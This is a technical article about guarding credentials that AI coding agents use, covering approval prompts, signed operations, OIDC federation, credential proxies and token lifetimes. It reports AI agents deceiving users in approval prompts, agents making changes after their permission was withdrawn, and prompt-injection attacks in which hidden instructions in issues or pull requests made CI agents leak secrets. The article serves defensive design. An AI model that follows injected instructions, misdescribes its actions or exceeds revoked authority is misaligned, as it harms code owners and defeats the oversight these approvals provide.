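But the developer can't approve the 2 a.m. request at 7 a.m., because SUDP's freshness token expires after a few minutes. The token isn't part of the operation's description, so a custodian could save the description overnight and generate a new token when the developer opens the request. If the custodian also saved the package file, it could publish the release even after the cloud session had ended.

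Agent Authenticator would have to prepare a new request in the morning, because the service's challenge may have expired by then. The old request's counter may also be out of date. In Ganesan's design, the service revokes a key if its counter fails to increase. Suppose Agent Authenticator held a request with counter 12 until morning while the AI agent made other calls to the same service. Those calls would have raised the counter past 12, so sending the held request would get the AI agent locked out.

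### Whether the prompt matches the operation

A signature over the exact operation is only useful if the developer sees that operation. The authenticator can't display it, as Kodathala and colleagues note, so the developer has to rely on the page or app that shows the prompt.

The safest approach is to build the prompt from the pending operation and leave out the AI agent's description. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 609 combinations of a task and an attack, in which the agent lied about what it was doing. The approver was a program that compared the prompt with the task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the prompt and 3% of the time when trusted software wrote it. For a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, the trusted prompt made no difference until the researchers removed the agent's explanation from the screen, which reduced the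 success rate to 5%.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a browser that an AI agent controls. The browser reads the recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit, and shows them in a prompt in a part of the window that web pages can't change. It checks the form again before sending it. Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this prompt, depending on the language model, and never with it. A program again played the user, so the results show that the prompt was accurate but don't show whether people would read it.

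SUDP requires a complete and accurate display, but its published code doesn't provide one. Whoever deploys the custodian software must build the display and the adapters that translate tool calls into operations, according to the software's documentation, docs.rs' *sudp 0.2.1*. The software also doesn't make the final call to the service, according to docs.rs' *Crate sudp*.

Mistakes in an adapter could be serious. npm packages have tags that control which version people get by default. If an adapter left the tag out of what the developer signs, the developer might approve a test release that then went to every user by default. The signature would still be valid because it wouldn't cover the tag.

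### Whether the developer can judge it

An accurate prompt can still be hard to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line, which technical users can judge but others usually can't. Even technical users can miss what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. An operation-bound approval could include a hash of that file, so that the approval wouldn't apply if the file changed, but the developer would still have to know what the code does.

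Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 people, who made 960 decisions about an AI agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each person saw one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
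| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the original instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show how earlier steps led to this one | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

People who saw the exact details, which are roughly what SUDP and Agent Authenticator are meant to show, still approved 43% of the unsafe requests. Often the problem lay in an earlier step. In one scenario, the user had told the AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file, which looked fine unless the reviewer knew it contained the raw invoices.

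Giving people more information clearly helped. Arranging it better may have helped too, but the difference between the last two prompts could be chance. The participants were also unpaid volunteers who saw far more bad requests than a developer would. A developer who has approved 200 good requests in a row would probably check the next one less carefully.

A developer is much more likely to read five approval prompts properly than 40, which is a good reason to ask less often. At 33 seconds each, 40 approvals would take 22 minutes and five would take less than three. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some users turn off approvals altogether to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Yu and colleagues accept that their protocol can't fix poor judgment. If the developer approves a dangerous operation that the prompt describes accurately, the custodian will carry it out.

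### How far to trust the custodian

SUDP protects secrets from the AI agent by giving them to the custodian, which becomes the more valuable target. An attacker who controls the custodian while it handles one approved call can copy the token. Because all the secrets are in the same encrypted block, approving an npm release also exposes the key for the production server.

Standing grants make this worse because the custodian needs *W* each time it decrypts a secret, so it has to keep *W* until the grant expires. In the overnight example, the custodian could decrypt every stored secret from 11 p.m. until morning, and so could anyone who broke into it. Single-use grants limit that exposure to a moment, but they would stop the AI agent's work. A team that needs standing grants could use one custodian for routine tokens and another for the production key.

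The custodian must also run where the AI agent can't change it. A custodian in the same container and under the same account as the agent would offer little protection. If the custodian runs on a remote machine, the phone has to encrypt the grant for that custodian, since anyone who sees *W* and has a copy of the stored data can decrypt everything. The phone also has to check the custodian's public key, for instance by scanning a QR code from a trusted screen, because an attacker could otherwise substitute their own key.

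Taking over Agent Authenticator exposes less, because the attacker still can't copy keys out of secure hardware, but they may be able to request signatures while in control. On a laptop, the program tries to sign only for processes it launched, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process made a request. Malware might therefore get routine actions signed, although high-risk actions would still need the developer's passkey.

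### Which services would have to change

SUDP requires no changes to services such as npm or GitHub, which receive a normal request with a normal token. The developer's team has to write and maintain an adapter for each tool. However, the service can't require an approval, so an AI agent that finds a copy of the token on the laptop can bypass the custodian.

Agent Authenticator could prevent this, but only if services store mandates, verify the signatures and counters, and reject high-risk actions that lack a person's approval. Ganesan tries to make adoption easier by building on existing standards such as OAuth. If a service supports none of these standards, Agent Authenticator can hold an ordinary token and use it on the AI agent's behalf. The service then can't check the approval, so the developer has to trust Agent Authenticator much as they would trust a SUDP custodian.

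Git over SSH is difficult for both designs. Ganesan proposes a new type of SSH key whose signatures include the flags and the mandate hash, but GitHub's servers would have to support the new key type. Even then, the login signature would be made too early to cover the repository or the commits, so GitHub would have to request a second signature after the AI agent had specified what it was pushing.

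With SUDP, a team could avoid the problem by having the custodian push over HTTPS with a token. The operation could then include the repository and a hash of the data. The adapter would also have to unpack that data and list the branch and commits, because a developer looking at a phone can't review a hash.

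## Short-lived credentials issued per task

Forwarding, second-device approval and signed operations all need a person at some point during the agent's work. A team can instead let the agent use credentials without a person present and restrict what each credential can do. A short-lived credential expires within minutes or hours, and a platform usually issues it for one job or session.

Limits on time, scope and place replace the touch that confirms a person is present. The credential expires at a set time and covers only certain operations, such as pushes to one repository. Only a particular job or sandbox can obtain or use it. The developer doesn't need to be available, so a request at 3 a.m. succeeds or fails immediately.

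### Identity federation on a CI runner

A CI job that deploys software needs access to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A team can store an AWS key in GitHub for its jobs, but that key is a bearer credential that works until somebody replaces it. Identity federation removes the need for a stored key. The CI platform signs a statement about the job, and the cloud provider exchanges it for a temporary credential.

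GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. With AWS it runs like this:

1. In advance, an administrator tells AWS to trust identity tokens from GitHub. The administrator also creates a role, a set of permissions that a program can borrow, and writes a rule for which jobs may borrow it.
2. A push starts a job. The job's configuration includes the permission `id-token: write`, which only lets it request an identity token.
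3. The job requests the token. GitHub fills in facts about the job, called claims, and signs them.
4. The job sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants.
5. AWS checks the signature and the expiry time, then compares the claims with the rule.
6. If they match, AWS returns a temporary set of keys. According to AWS, these last one hour by default.

A token for a job on the main branch might contain these claims, adapted from GitHub's example:

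```
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "event_name": "push",
  "actor": "octocat",
  "sha": "example-sha",
  "iat": 1632493567,
  "exp": 1632493867
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is GitHub, and the audience, `aud`, is the AWS service the token is for. The subject, `sub`, identifies the repository and branch, and `sha` identifies the commit. The token expires 300 seconds after it is issued, so the job has five minutes to exchange it.

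The administrator's rule, which AWS calls a trust policy, could require two exact matches:

- The audience must be `sts.amazonaws.com`.
- The subject must be `repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`.

Suppose an AI agent works on a branch called `agent/fix-login`. Its pushes start jobs too, but those jobs have a different subject:

| Job | End of the subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
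| Deployment after a merge to main | `:ref:refs/heads/main` | Accepted |
| Tests after the AI agent pushes to its branch | `:ref:refs/heads/agent/fix-login` | Refused |
| Tests on the AI agent's pull request | `:pull_request` | Refused |

The AI agent can't change these results by editing the token, because that would invalidate GitHub's signature.

The token contains the repository, branch and commit, which an SSH login signature lacks, but the token has no equivalent of the user presence bit. Its `actor` claim identifies the account that started the run. If the AI agent pushes with its owner's credential, the claim identifies the owner's account even when the owner is asleep.

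### Rules that accept too many jobs

All GitHub customers' tokens have the same issuer, so a rule that checks only the issuer would accept a job from a stranger's repository. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* therefore tells administrators to set at least one condition. The audience alone is a poor condition, because a job can request a token with a custom audience.

A condition on the subject can also be too broad. GitHub's guide for AWS includes an example that ends in `:*` and accepts every branch, pull request and environment in a repository. With that rule, an AI agent that can push to any branch can start a job that gets the role. If the agent's credential also lets it change workflow files, which define what jobs do, the agent can choose the commands the job runs with that role.

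A GitHub environment is a named deployment target, such as `prod`. When a job refers to one, the token's subject contains the environment's name and leaves out the branch. A rule for `environment:prod` could therefore accept a job from the AI agent's branch. GitHub recommends adding protection rules to the environment, and these can limit which branches deploy to it.

A team can also require the job to use a particular workflow file stored in another repository that the AI agent has no permission to edit. GitHub's tokens identify this file in the `job_workflow_ref` claim. According to GitHub's guide, AWS can't check such custom claims separately, so the team has to configure GitHub to include the file's path in the token's subject claim.

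Until recently, reused names were also a weakness. If an organisation gave up its name on GitHub, somebody else could register it, create a repository with the old name and get tokens with the same subject. GitHub (2026) fixed this by adding permanent ID numbers, shown after each `@` in the example. Repositories created, renamed or transferred to a new owner after 15 July 2026 get them automatically. Other repositories keep the previous format unless somebody opts in, so a team with an older repository should check which format it uses.

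Some AI agents outside ordinary CI jobs can also use federation. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* explains that the company's cloud agents can request a token signed by Cursor and present it to AWS, Google Cloud, Azure or another service that accepts such tokens. It recommends this over storing long-lived keys. An AI agent can also use federation to access its own language model. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents as CI jobs, a short-lived Google Cloud token can replace a stored key for Google's Gemini models.

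### Claude Code cloud sessions

Federation requires the receiving service to accept signed identity tokens. Many services accept only an ordinary token or password, and for these a team can use a credential proxy outside the sandbox.

Anthropic uses one for Claude Code sessions that run on its own servers. Each session gets a new virtual machine (VM) with a copy of the repository. The developer connects a GitHub account beforehand, and Anthropic keeps the GitHub credential encrypted on its servers. A push then works as follows:

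1. The AI agent runs `git push` in the VM. Git sends the request with a scoped credential meant for the proxy.
2. The proxy verifies that credential and checks that it allows this kind of request.
3. The proxy replaces the scoped credential with the real GitHub token and sends the request on.
4. GitHub processes it like any other push from that account.

If the AI agent prints the variable that normally holds a GitHub token, it finds only the text `proxy-injected`.

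Anthropic's proxy also blocks the AI agent from deleting branches or pushing tags, and it forwards GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It doesn't limit which branches the agent can update. Anthropic tells developers to set that limit with branch protection rules on GitHub.

A developer can accidentally bypass the protection by setting `GH_TOKEN` in the environment's settings. That token goes into the VM unchanged, and the AI agent and anyone else who uses the environment can read it. When sessions run on a company's own machines, the company has to supply the Git credentials itself.

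For other services, Anthropic offers network secrets. The developer stores a key and lists the hosts that should receive it, and a proxy adds the key after a request leaves the VM. The secret applies to every session in that environment, whoever started it, until somebody deletes it. The proxy never adds keys to requests to npm, PyPI and several other public package registries. An AI agent therefore can't use a network secret to publish a package there, and a developer who wants it to publish from the session may be tempted to put a token in an environment variable.

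### Who holds the long-lived credential

Short-lived or hidden credentials usually depend on a long-lived one that somebody else stores. The products differ in who that is:

| Product | What the AI agent's sandbox holds | Who holds the long-lived credential |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, hosted by Anthropic | A scoped credential for the proxy | Anthropic |
| Docker sandbox on the developer's computer | A placeholder | The developer's computer or password manager |
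| Docker cloud sandbox | At most a placeholder | Docker's cloud secret store |
| Managed agents in Google's Gemini API | A dummy token | The developer, who gives Google a copy |
| Cursor cloud agents, hosted by Cursor | A working GitHub token for that run | Cursor |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | No credential for ordinary Git pushes | GitHub |

Docker's local sandboxes keep the credential closest to its owner, on the developer's own computer. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* describes how a program there can fetch the GitHub token with `gh auth token` and add it to requests as they leave the sandbox. The program caches the token for 55 minutes, then runs the command again. This doesn't make the GitHub token itself short-lived, so a copy stolen from the computer would keep working.

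Docker can also fetch the credential from 1Password, either every 55 minutes or for each use. Fetching it for each use is stricter, but it may trigger the fingerprint prompt described earlier, because Docker runs 1Password's `op` tool on the developer's computer. An AI agent working overnight would then probably get stuck once 1Password locked. The 55-minute setting would delay this by less than an hour.

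In Docker's cloud version, the proxy adds the key based on the request's destination. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* says that, by default, a key is available to all of the account's cloud sandboxes, though the developer can limit an API key or token to one sandbox. It also warns against signing in from inside the sandbox, because that can write credentials to files that later end up in templates and snapshots.

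*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes a setup for Google's managed agents in which the developer creates a personal GitHub token and passes it to Google's API. A proxy then replaces a dummy token with the real one. This hides the real token well, but the proxy adds the same token however long the task takes. The post recommends restricting the token to the repositories the agent needs.

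Cursor puts a working token in a hosted AI agent's sandbox. The token comes from Cursor's GitHub App, and the agent uses it to push code, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*. A GitHub App is an integration that a repository's owner installs and grants permissions to. Users in *Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write despite GitHub App being granted Issues* found that the token could push code but couldn't edit issues, although they had given the app permission to do both. A platform can therefore issue a token with fewer permissions than the app has. GitHub App tokens are valid for one hour, according to nullplatform's *Authenticate private repos with a GitHub App*.

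OpenAI's Codex also used short-lived GitHub tokens inside its cloud containers. In March 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust reported a flaw that could have exposed these tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). A proxy would have left less in the containers to steal. OpenAI makes other secrets available while a script sets up the container, then removes them before the AI agent starts.

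Companies that hold credentials for many customers are attractive targets, and a break-in at one could expose far more than a break-in on one developer's laptop. Docker's local sandboxes avoid that risk. GitHub's AI agent doesn't add another company that holds credentials, because GitHub already controls the repositories.

### What a thief gets

A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, so the shorter lifetime reduces the average exposure by a factor of 2,160.

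Delay helps too. Many stolen tokens come from logs or backups that an attacker reads some time after the copy was made. If a token lasts for a time *L* and the thief first tries it after a delay *D*, the chance that it still works is:

`(L − D) / L`, or zero if *D* is longer than *L*

| Token lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Chance that it works 30 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | More than 99.9% |
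| 12 hours | 6 hours | 96% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0% |

These figures assume that nobody notices and revokes the token. They also assume the token is exposed at a random moment, which is reasonable for a leaked log but too optimistic if an attacker controls the AI agent. That attacker can take each token as soon as it arrives and use it for the full hour. If the session runs from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. and keeps renewing its tokens, the attacker has access for eight hours.

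Short lifetimes protect best against people who find old tokens, and much less against attackers who are ready to use them. Even a 30-minute lifetime gives enough time to a program like the one at Matrix.org, which acted as soon as a developer connected.

When a proxy holds the real credential, an attacker may get nothing useful. A placeholder stolen from a Docker sandbox doesn't work anywhere else, so the attacker has to send requests from inside the sandbox and loses access when the session ends.

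### A misled AI agent with a valid credential

An attacker who can mislead the AI agent doesn't need to steal its credentials. For example, an agent in a Claude Code cloud session could follow instructions hidden in a bug report, add a backdoor and push it to the main branch.

The scoped credential is valid, the repository belongs to the session and the push updates a branch, so the proxy adds the real token and forwards the request. If main has no branch protection, GitHub accepts the push and starts the deployment job. That job's token has the subject the AWS rule requires, so AWS issues a credential and the job deploys the backdoor. The attack might take ten minutes, and the AI agent never receives a GitHub token or an AWS key.

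This example is invented, but it follows from how the systems work. The proxy checks which session sent the request, and AWS checks which job is running, but neither check shows whether the developer wanted this change. Yu and colleagues found the same gap in the proxies they rated.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and came to a similar conclusion about credentials in general. A workload identity, such as the one a CI job gets, proves which program is running but not that the user approved the task. A permission called `files.read` doesn't record which files the user had in mind or who may receive them.

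One recommendation is to issue access only when the AI agent proposes a specific action, after checking that action against the user's task. An agent that needs a production key for one call at 5 a.m. would not have it at midnight. This leaves less time for misuse, but someone still has to express the task in a form that software can check. Surapani and colleagues found no widely adopted way to do that.

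Their review also separates the credential that identifies a program from the authority to act. OpenAI follows this principle when customers run Codex in their own environments. Code written by the AI agent can read the key that connects the environment to OpenAI, but the key can't authorize anything else. OpenAI advises customers to keep credentials for other services in a separate broker, which adds them to approved requests.

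Narrower permissions limit the damage more reliably than a shorter lifetime. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own pull request. By default, CI jobs don't run on its changes until someone with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button. In the backdoor example, the bad commit would stay on a separate branch without starting a deployment.

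Permissions can also allow more than they appear to. Some repositories have automation that deploys infrastructure when a trusted person writes a certain comment, so permission to write comments as that person is also permission to deploy. Claude Code can reply to review comments on a pull request under the user's GitHub name. Anthropic warns that these replies could trigger such automation and suggests turning the feature off for those repositories.

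### Where a person still decides

People make their decisions in these systems before the AI agent uses a credential. Someone connects the GitHub account or installs the app, and chooses the repositories. An administrator writes the federation rule. A developer usually starts the task.

Each of these can require a login with a security key, so a presence check may still take place, but its effect lasts much longer than that of a touch on `git push`. A rule that an administrator wrote in March can accept thousands of jobs by December, and most developers who benefit from it may never have read it. The AI agent's credentials should not allow it to change the rule, or it could grant itself access.

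Of these decisions, starting the task is the closest to the actual work, because the developer knows what they are asking for. GitHub lets only people with write access start its Copilot cloud agent, and never shows the agent comments from people without it. This makes it harder for strangers to get hidden instructions to the agent, though such instructions could still arrive in a software package or a file.

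However, a person doesn't have to start each task. Claude Code can run cloud tasks on a schedule or in response to GitHub events. Once a developer has asked it to watch a pull request, it will write and push a fix when a test fails or a reviewer comments, which may be several days after the developer's last decision.

### Tasks that outlast their credential

A fixed lifetime rarely matches the length of a task. GitHub describes the cloud credential as available only for the duration of the job, but AWS sets it to expire after a fixed time. If a job finishes in ten minutes, a copy of its one-hour credential works for another 50 minutes. The same credential would expire before a 90-minute job finished.

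One solution is to make credentials last longer. AWS's *maxSessionDuration* lets an administrator set a role's maximum session length from one to 12 hours. A 12-hour credential would last through an AI agent's overnight run, but a thief would have an average of six hours to use it, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour credential.

Renewal is usually better. A CI job can request another identity token from GitHub and exchange it for new AWS keys, and a proxy can renew a credential without involving the AI agent. Access lasts as long as the task, while a stolen credential still expires within the hour. The team needs a way to stop renewal when somebody cancels the task, and preferably a time limit on the task.

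Renewal doesn't help if a credential expires during an operation. A deployment to ten servers could lose access after updating six and leave two versions running. Jobs should therefore request the credential just before the deployment, after any slow tests have finished.

In a cloud session, Anthropic pauses the VM after a few minutes without activity and may later delete it, even if the task is unfinished. A session waiting for the user to approve certain tool calls counts as inactive, so it can expire during the wait. When the user reopens it, the conversation returns in a new VM, but commands still running are lost. The GitHub credential was never in the old VM, so the user shouldn't need to supply it again.

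### Effects that outlast the credential

A credential's expiry does not undo actions already taken with it. If an AI agent publishes a bad package at 2 a.m. with a token that expires at 3 a.m., people can still install the package at 4 a.m. An agent may also read an approval, spend an hour preparing a change, and then make the change after the owner has withdrawn the approval.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies that second problem in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. He collected 17 security advisories, covering three AI agent products, about cases where an approval didn't cover what the product did. In 12, the approval never matched the action. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so they show that the problem occurs but can't establish how common it is.

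He then tested how five language models react when they lose permission during a task. Each model powered an AI agent on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent started, he withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

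The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorized change when the service itself didn't check. Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

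The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the AI agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, GPT still went ahead eight times and Sonnet nine. The status tool helped only when the AI agent used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet in only 12. A clear notice worked much better, at least for the three strongest models.

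Santos-Grueiro concludes that the service making the change has to check the permission itself, in the same step as the change. Under his scheme, commit-time authorization, the service must have one complete and current justification:

- an approval that is still valid and covers this exact change
- facts that are still true, such as the version of the file that the owner approved
- earlier steps that have finished, where the change depends on them
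- a request that matches the approved change
- a task or branch that nobody has cancelled

All the evidence must belong to the same justification. Suppose a ticket has two approvals. One is still valid but covers version 7, and the other covers the current version, 8, but its owner has withdrawn it. A program that checked separately for a valid approval and for an approval of the current version could accept version 8 even though no valid approval covers it.

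In another experiment, OpenHands, an open-source AI agent for programming, fixed a bug, tested the fix and tried to publish it to production after its permission to do so had been withdrawn without notice. In runs with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, a service that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the permission accepted none. After being refused, the agent published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of the 12 runs, as its instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. With all three models, the agent made its first attempt without checking its permission.

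The protected service blocked every violation because the experiment defined violations by the same rule the service enforced. The result therefore shows that a service can enforce such a rule while the AI agent continues permitted work, but not that teams will write complete rules. The scheme also has to cover every route to the change, because it would not help if the AI agent could publish with another token that bypassed the check.

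Often one service approves a change and another makes it, much as GitHub vouches for a job and AWS grants the access. For this case, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a very short-lived permit for one exact change, which the other service accepts only once. In tests on cloud machines with 16 programs working on separate targets, at least 99.69% of changes finished within 300 milliseconds. Requests took about 50 milliseconds, and Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker was on average less than a millisecond slower than a program that applied the same policy directly. A permit can still remain valid after approval is withdrawn, but only for a fraction of a second instead of up to an hour.

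Neither a short lifetime nor a last-moment check stops an AI agent from taking a harmful action that it is allowed to take. The agent may also use a one-hour credential to create something that lasts longer, such as another access token, a new SSH key or a scheduled job. The attacker at Matrix.org did this by installing their own key. A team can reduce the risk by not letting AI agents create credentials, and by letting them prepare a release but not publish it. If an agent has misused a credential, the team should also look for anything the agent created while the credential was valid, since revoking the credential may not remove it.

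## Running with no human check on credential use

Teams that issue short-lived credentials replace the touch requirement with other limits. Many developers turn the check off without replacing it, often because it keeps stopping an AI agent's work. How much protection they lose depends mostly on whether a thief can then copy the credential.

### Ways to drop the check

A developer with a FIDO security key has to turn off the touch in two places. Both steps are described by dreknix, in *Using OpenSSH with FIDO2 Hardware Keys*, for cases where touching the key isn't feasible. The developer first creates the key with an extra option:

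```
ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk -O no-touch-required -f ~/.ssh/id_agent
```

For a key that signs without a touch, the server's administrator puts `no-touch-required` at the start of the key's line in `authorized_keys`, the file that lists the keys an account accepts. Without this option, the server refuses the login because the presence bit in the signature is not set. The same line can restrict the key to a single command, which is sensible for a key that signs unattended. GitHub users can't edit this file, so GitHub decides whether to accept a signature made without a touch.

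The private key still never leaves the hardware. A thief who steals the security key normally needs the handle file from the laptop too. The exception is a resident key, which anyone with the device and its PIN can load onto another computer. But while the security key is plugged in, any program that can reach the SSH agent can log in any number of times. It can also use one of those logins to install a new key, as the attacker did at Matrix.org, and that key works from anywhere.

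For a key in a laptop's secure chip, the developer chooses whether to require authentication when creating the key. Secretive, the SSH agent from the coffee-shop setup, can create a key that requires none, and the chip then signs without prompting anyone. Nobody can copy this key either. However, an ordinary SSH signature has no bit recording whether a person was present, so an administrator who wants to ban such keys can't detect them.

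When an approval is cached, a human checks only the first request. An SSH key in 1Password still can't be copied while the approval lasts, but a token fetched through `op` can, and the copy remains after the approval expires.

Leaving commits unsigned doesn't give the AI agent new access, because the agent still needs a credential to push. It does make a bad commit harder to trace, because Git accepts any name and email address as the author. An investigator has only the server's record of which account pushed the commit. Signing the whole batch later, as the developer in the coffee shop does, shows only that he was present when he signed.

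Keeping a long-lived token in a container or a CI secret store gives up the most protection. The store encrypts the token until a job starts, then gives the job a readable copy. Any program in the job may be able to send that copy elsewhere, and the main remaining protection is the limit on what the token permits.

This is the weakest option, and it is common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A separate survey of public GitHub found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for this protocol, 2,117 of which were valid.

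### The case for dropping it

An AI agent in a sandbox can damage only what the sandbox contains and what its credentials allow. InfoQ (2026) describes Anthropic's original design for Claude Cowork, which ran the AI agent in a virtual machine with access to one chosen workspace. The credentials stayed in the host's keychain, so code in the virtual machine could not copy them. This kind of isolation, combined with narrow permissions, already removes much of the danger that a touch is meant to prevent.

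The approval prompt can also block work. In the overnight example, an AI agent that needed a fresh approval for each of its 40 calls completed none of them. Preventing a theft that may never happen does not justify losing that much work every night.

Requiring a person's approval may not add much protection either. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests, and a blinking key provides no description. An attacker who can try again has a better chance. If each attempt had a 55% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 91% of the time (1 − 0.45³ ≈ 0.91). People would probably become suspicious after refusing the first request, but only if they noticed that it was bad.

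A check that annoys people can make them less safe. The developer whose shell prompted for a fingerprint at every command ended up writing tokens to plain files. For Git servers that allow it, a hardware key that requires no touch is much safer than a token in a plain file.

The sandbox argument has a known gap. In the Cowork design, a malicious file got Claude to upload workspace files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own API, which was on the list of permitted addresses. Anthropic responded with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. The incident supports building better sandboxes, but it doesn't justify keeping a touch requirement, because the upload presumably used the attacker's credential and so wouldn't have triggered a prompt on the user's credentials.

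### Nx: tokens copied from developers' machines

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool installed around six million times a week. According to Choda, who writes about breaches of machine credentials, the attackers had stolen the project's npm publishing token by exploiting one of its GitHub Actions workflows. When a developer installed an infected version, a script searched the computer for tokens, SSH keys and cloud credentials, then uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

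GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. In its summary, the company counts each repository as one developer's machine, which is probably roughly accurate. The secrets leaked over about 15 hours on 27 August, and half of them still worked when GitGuardian checked.

The next day, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in those repositories, of which 11,168 were valid.

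The script also tried to get AI agents on 366 machines to search for secrets, but only 95 of the machines produced the requested file. GitGuardian believes many of the agents refused, and some explicitly objected to what looked like credential theft. Their refusals probably protected few victims, because the script also searched for credentials itself.

A hardware key would have stopped part of the theft during the search. A copied FIDO key file is useless without the device, and many victims probably had a Secure Enclave that could have held their SSH key, since 85% of the infected machines were Macs. But the most common secrets were for GitHub, npm, AWS and OpenAI, and moving an SSH key into hardware doesn't protect a token stored in a file.

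A touch requirement would have stopped the upload only if it had protected the GitHub token itself. A script that finds a readable token never triggers a prompt, even when the developer is at the keyboard.

**A short expiry** would have prevented most of the second day's damage, because a one-hour token stolen on 27 August would have been useless on the 28th. It would not have stopped the first upload, which happened as soon as the script found the credentials. It might not have protected Nx's own publishing token either, since an attacker who controls a workflow can use a short-lived token while the job runs.

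Ganesan expects that Agent Authenticator would have blocked the theft, because there would have been no credentials on disk. The malicious script could not have copied them, but it might still get routine actions signed for as long as it runs. This is because Agent Authenticator accepts requests from processes that the AI agent started, and the script is one of those processes if the agent runs `npm install`.

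### Shai-Hulud: a worm that publishes itself

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in 2025 and 2026. As Ganesan summarises it, the worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and then published itself inside packages that its victims maintained, so people who installed those packages could become the next victims. Ganesan cites an Elastic Security Labs report on a 2026 wave that hit more than 400 packages.

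Ganesan blames long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. If the credentials had been impossible to copy, the attackers couldn't have used them elsewhere, but the worm might still have spread. Malware on a maintainer's computer can publish from that computer, and a hardware key that needs no touch would sign the malware's request.

Requiring a maintainer to touch a security key for each release would have stopped the attack chain at the publishing step, unless the maintainer touched the key while a malicious release was waiting for approval. npm would have had to enforce this requirement for every release, and it has offered tokens that bypass its two-factor check.

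A short expiry works differently here, because it reduces the number of victims who have anything useful to steal. Suppose that a fraction *q* of infected maintainers have a valid publishing token, and that each of them passes the worm to *R* other maintainers on average. The worm keeps growing only if:

`q × R > 1`

If every maintainer keeps a permanent token on the machine, *q* is 1, and the worm grows if each victim infects more than one other. If maintainers instead get a one-hour token for one release a month, *q* is about 1/720, and the worm grows only if each successful theft leads to more than 720 newly infected maintainers. These numbers are invented. A worm could also defeat the expiry by waiting on the machine until the next release. Requiring a touch would still help in that case, although the maintainer would be expecting a prompt.

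### Comment and Control: secrets leaked from CI

In the third case, researchers demonstrated an attack on AI agents on CI runners. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces the disclosure that security engineer Aonan Guan published on 15 April 2026. Guan showed that an outsider could take over three AI agents on GitHub Actions by putting instructions in a pull request or an issue. The agents then leaked the repository's API keys and access tokens.

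The products were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The secrets left through GitHub, for example as a finding in a security review, so a firewall that let the AI agent use GitHub would not have stopped them.

A job on a hosted runner can't reach a developer's security key, so requiring a touch would have prevented the leak only by preventing the job from running. A short expiry on the secrets would have helped if the attacker had collected them late, but an attacker who opens a pull request knows when the job will start and can watch for the result. A proxy outside the runner would have been more useful, because the AI agent would have had no real credential to leak. The attacker could still have tried to make the AI agent misuse its access.

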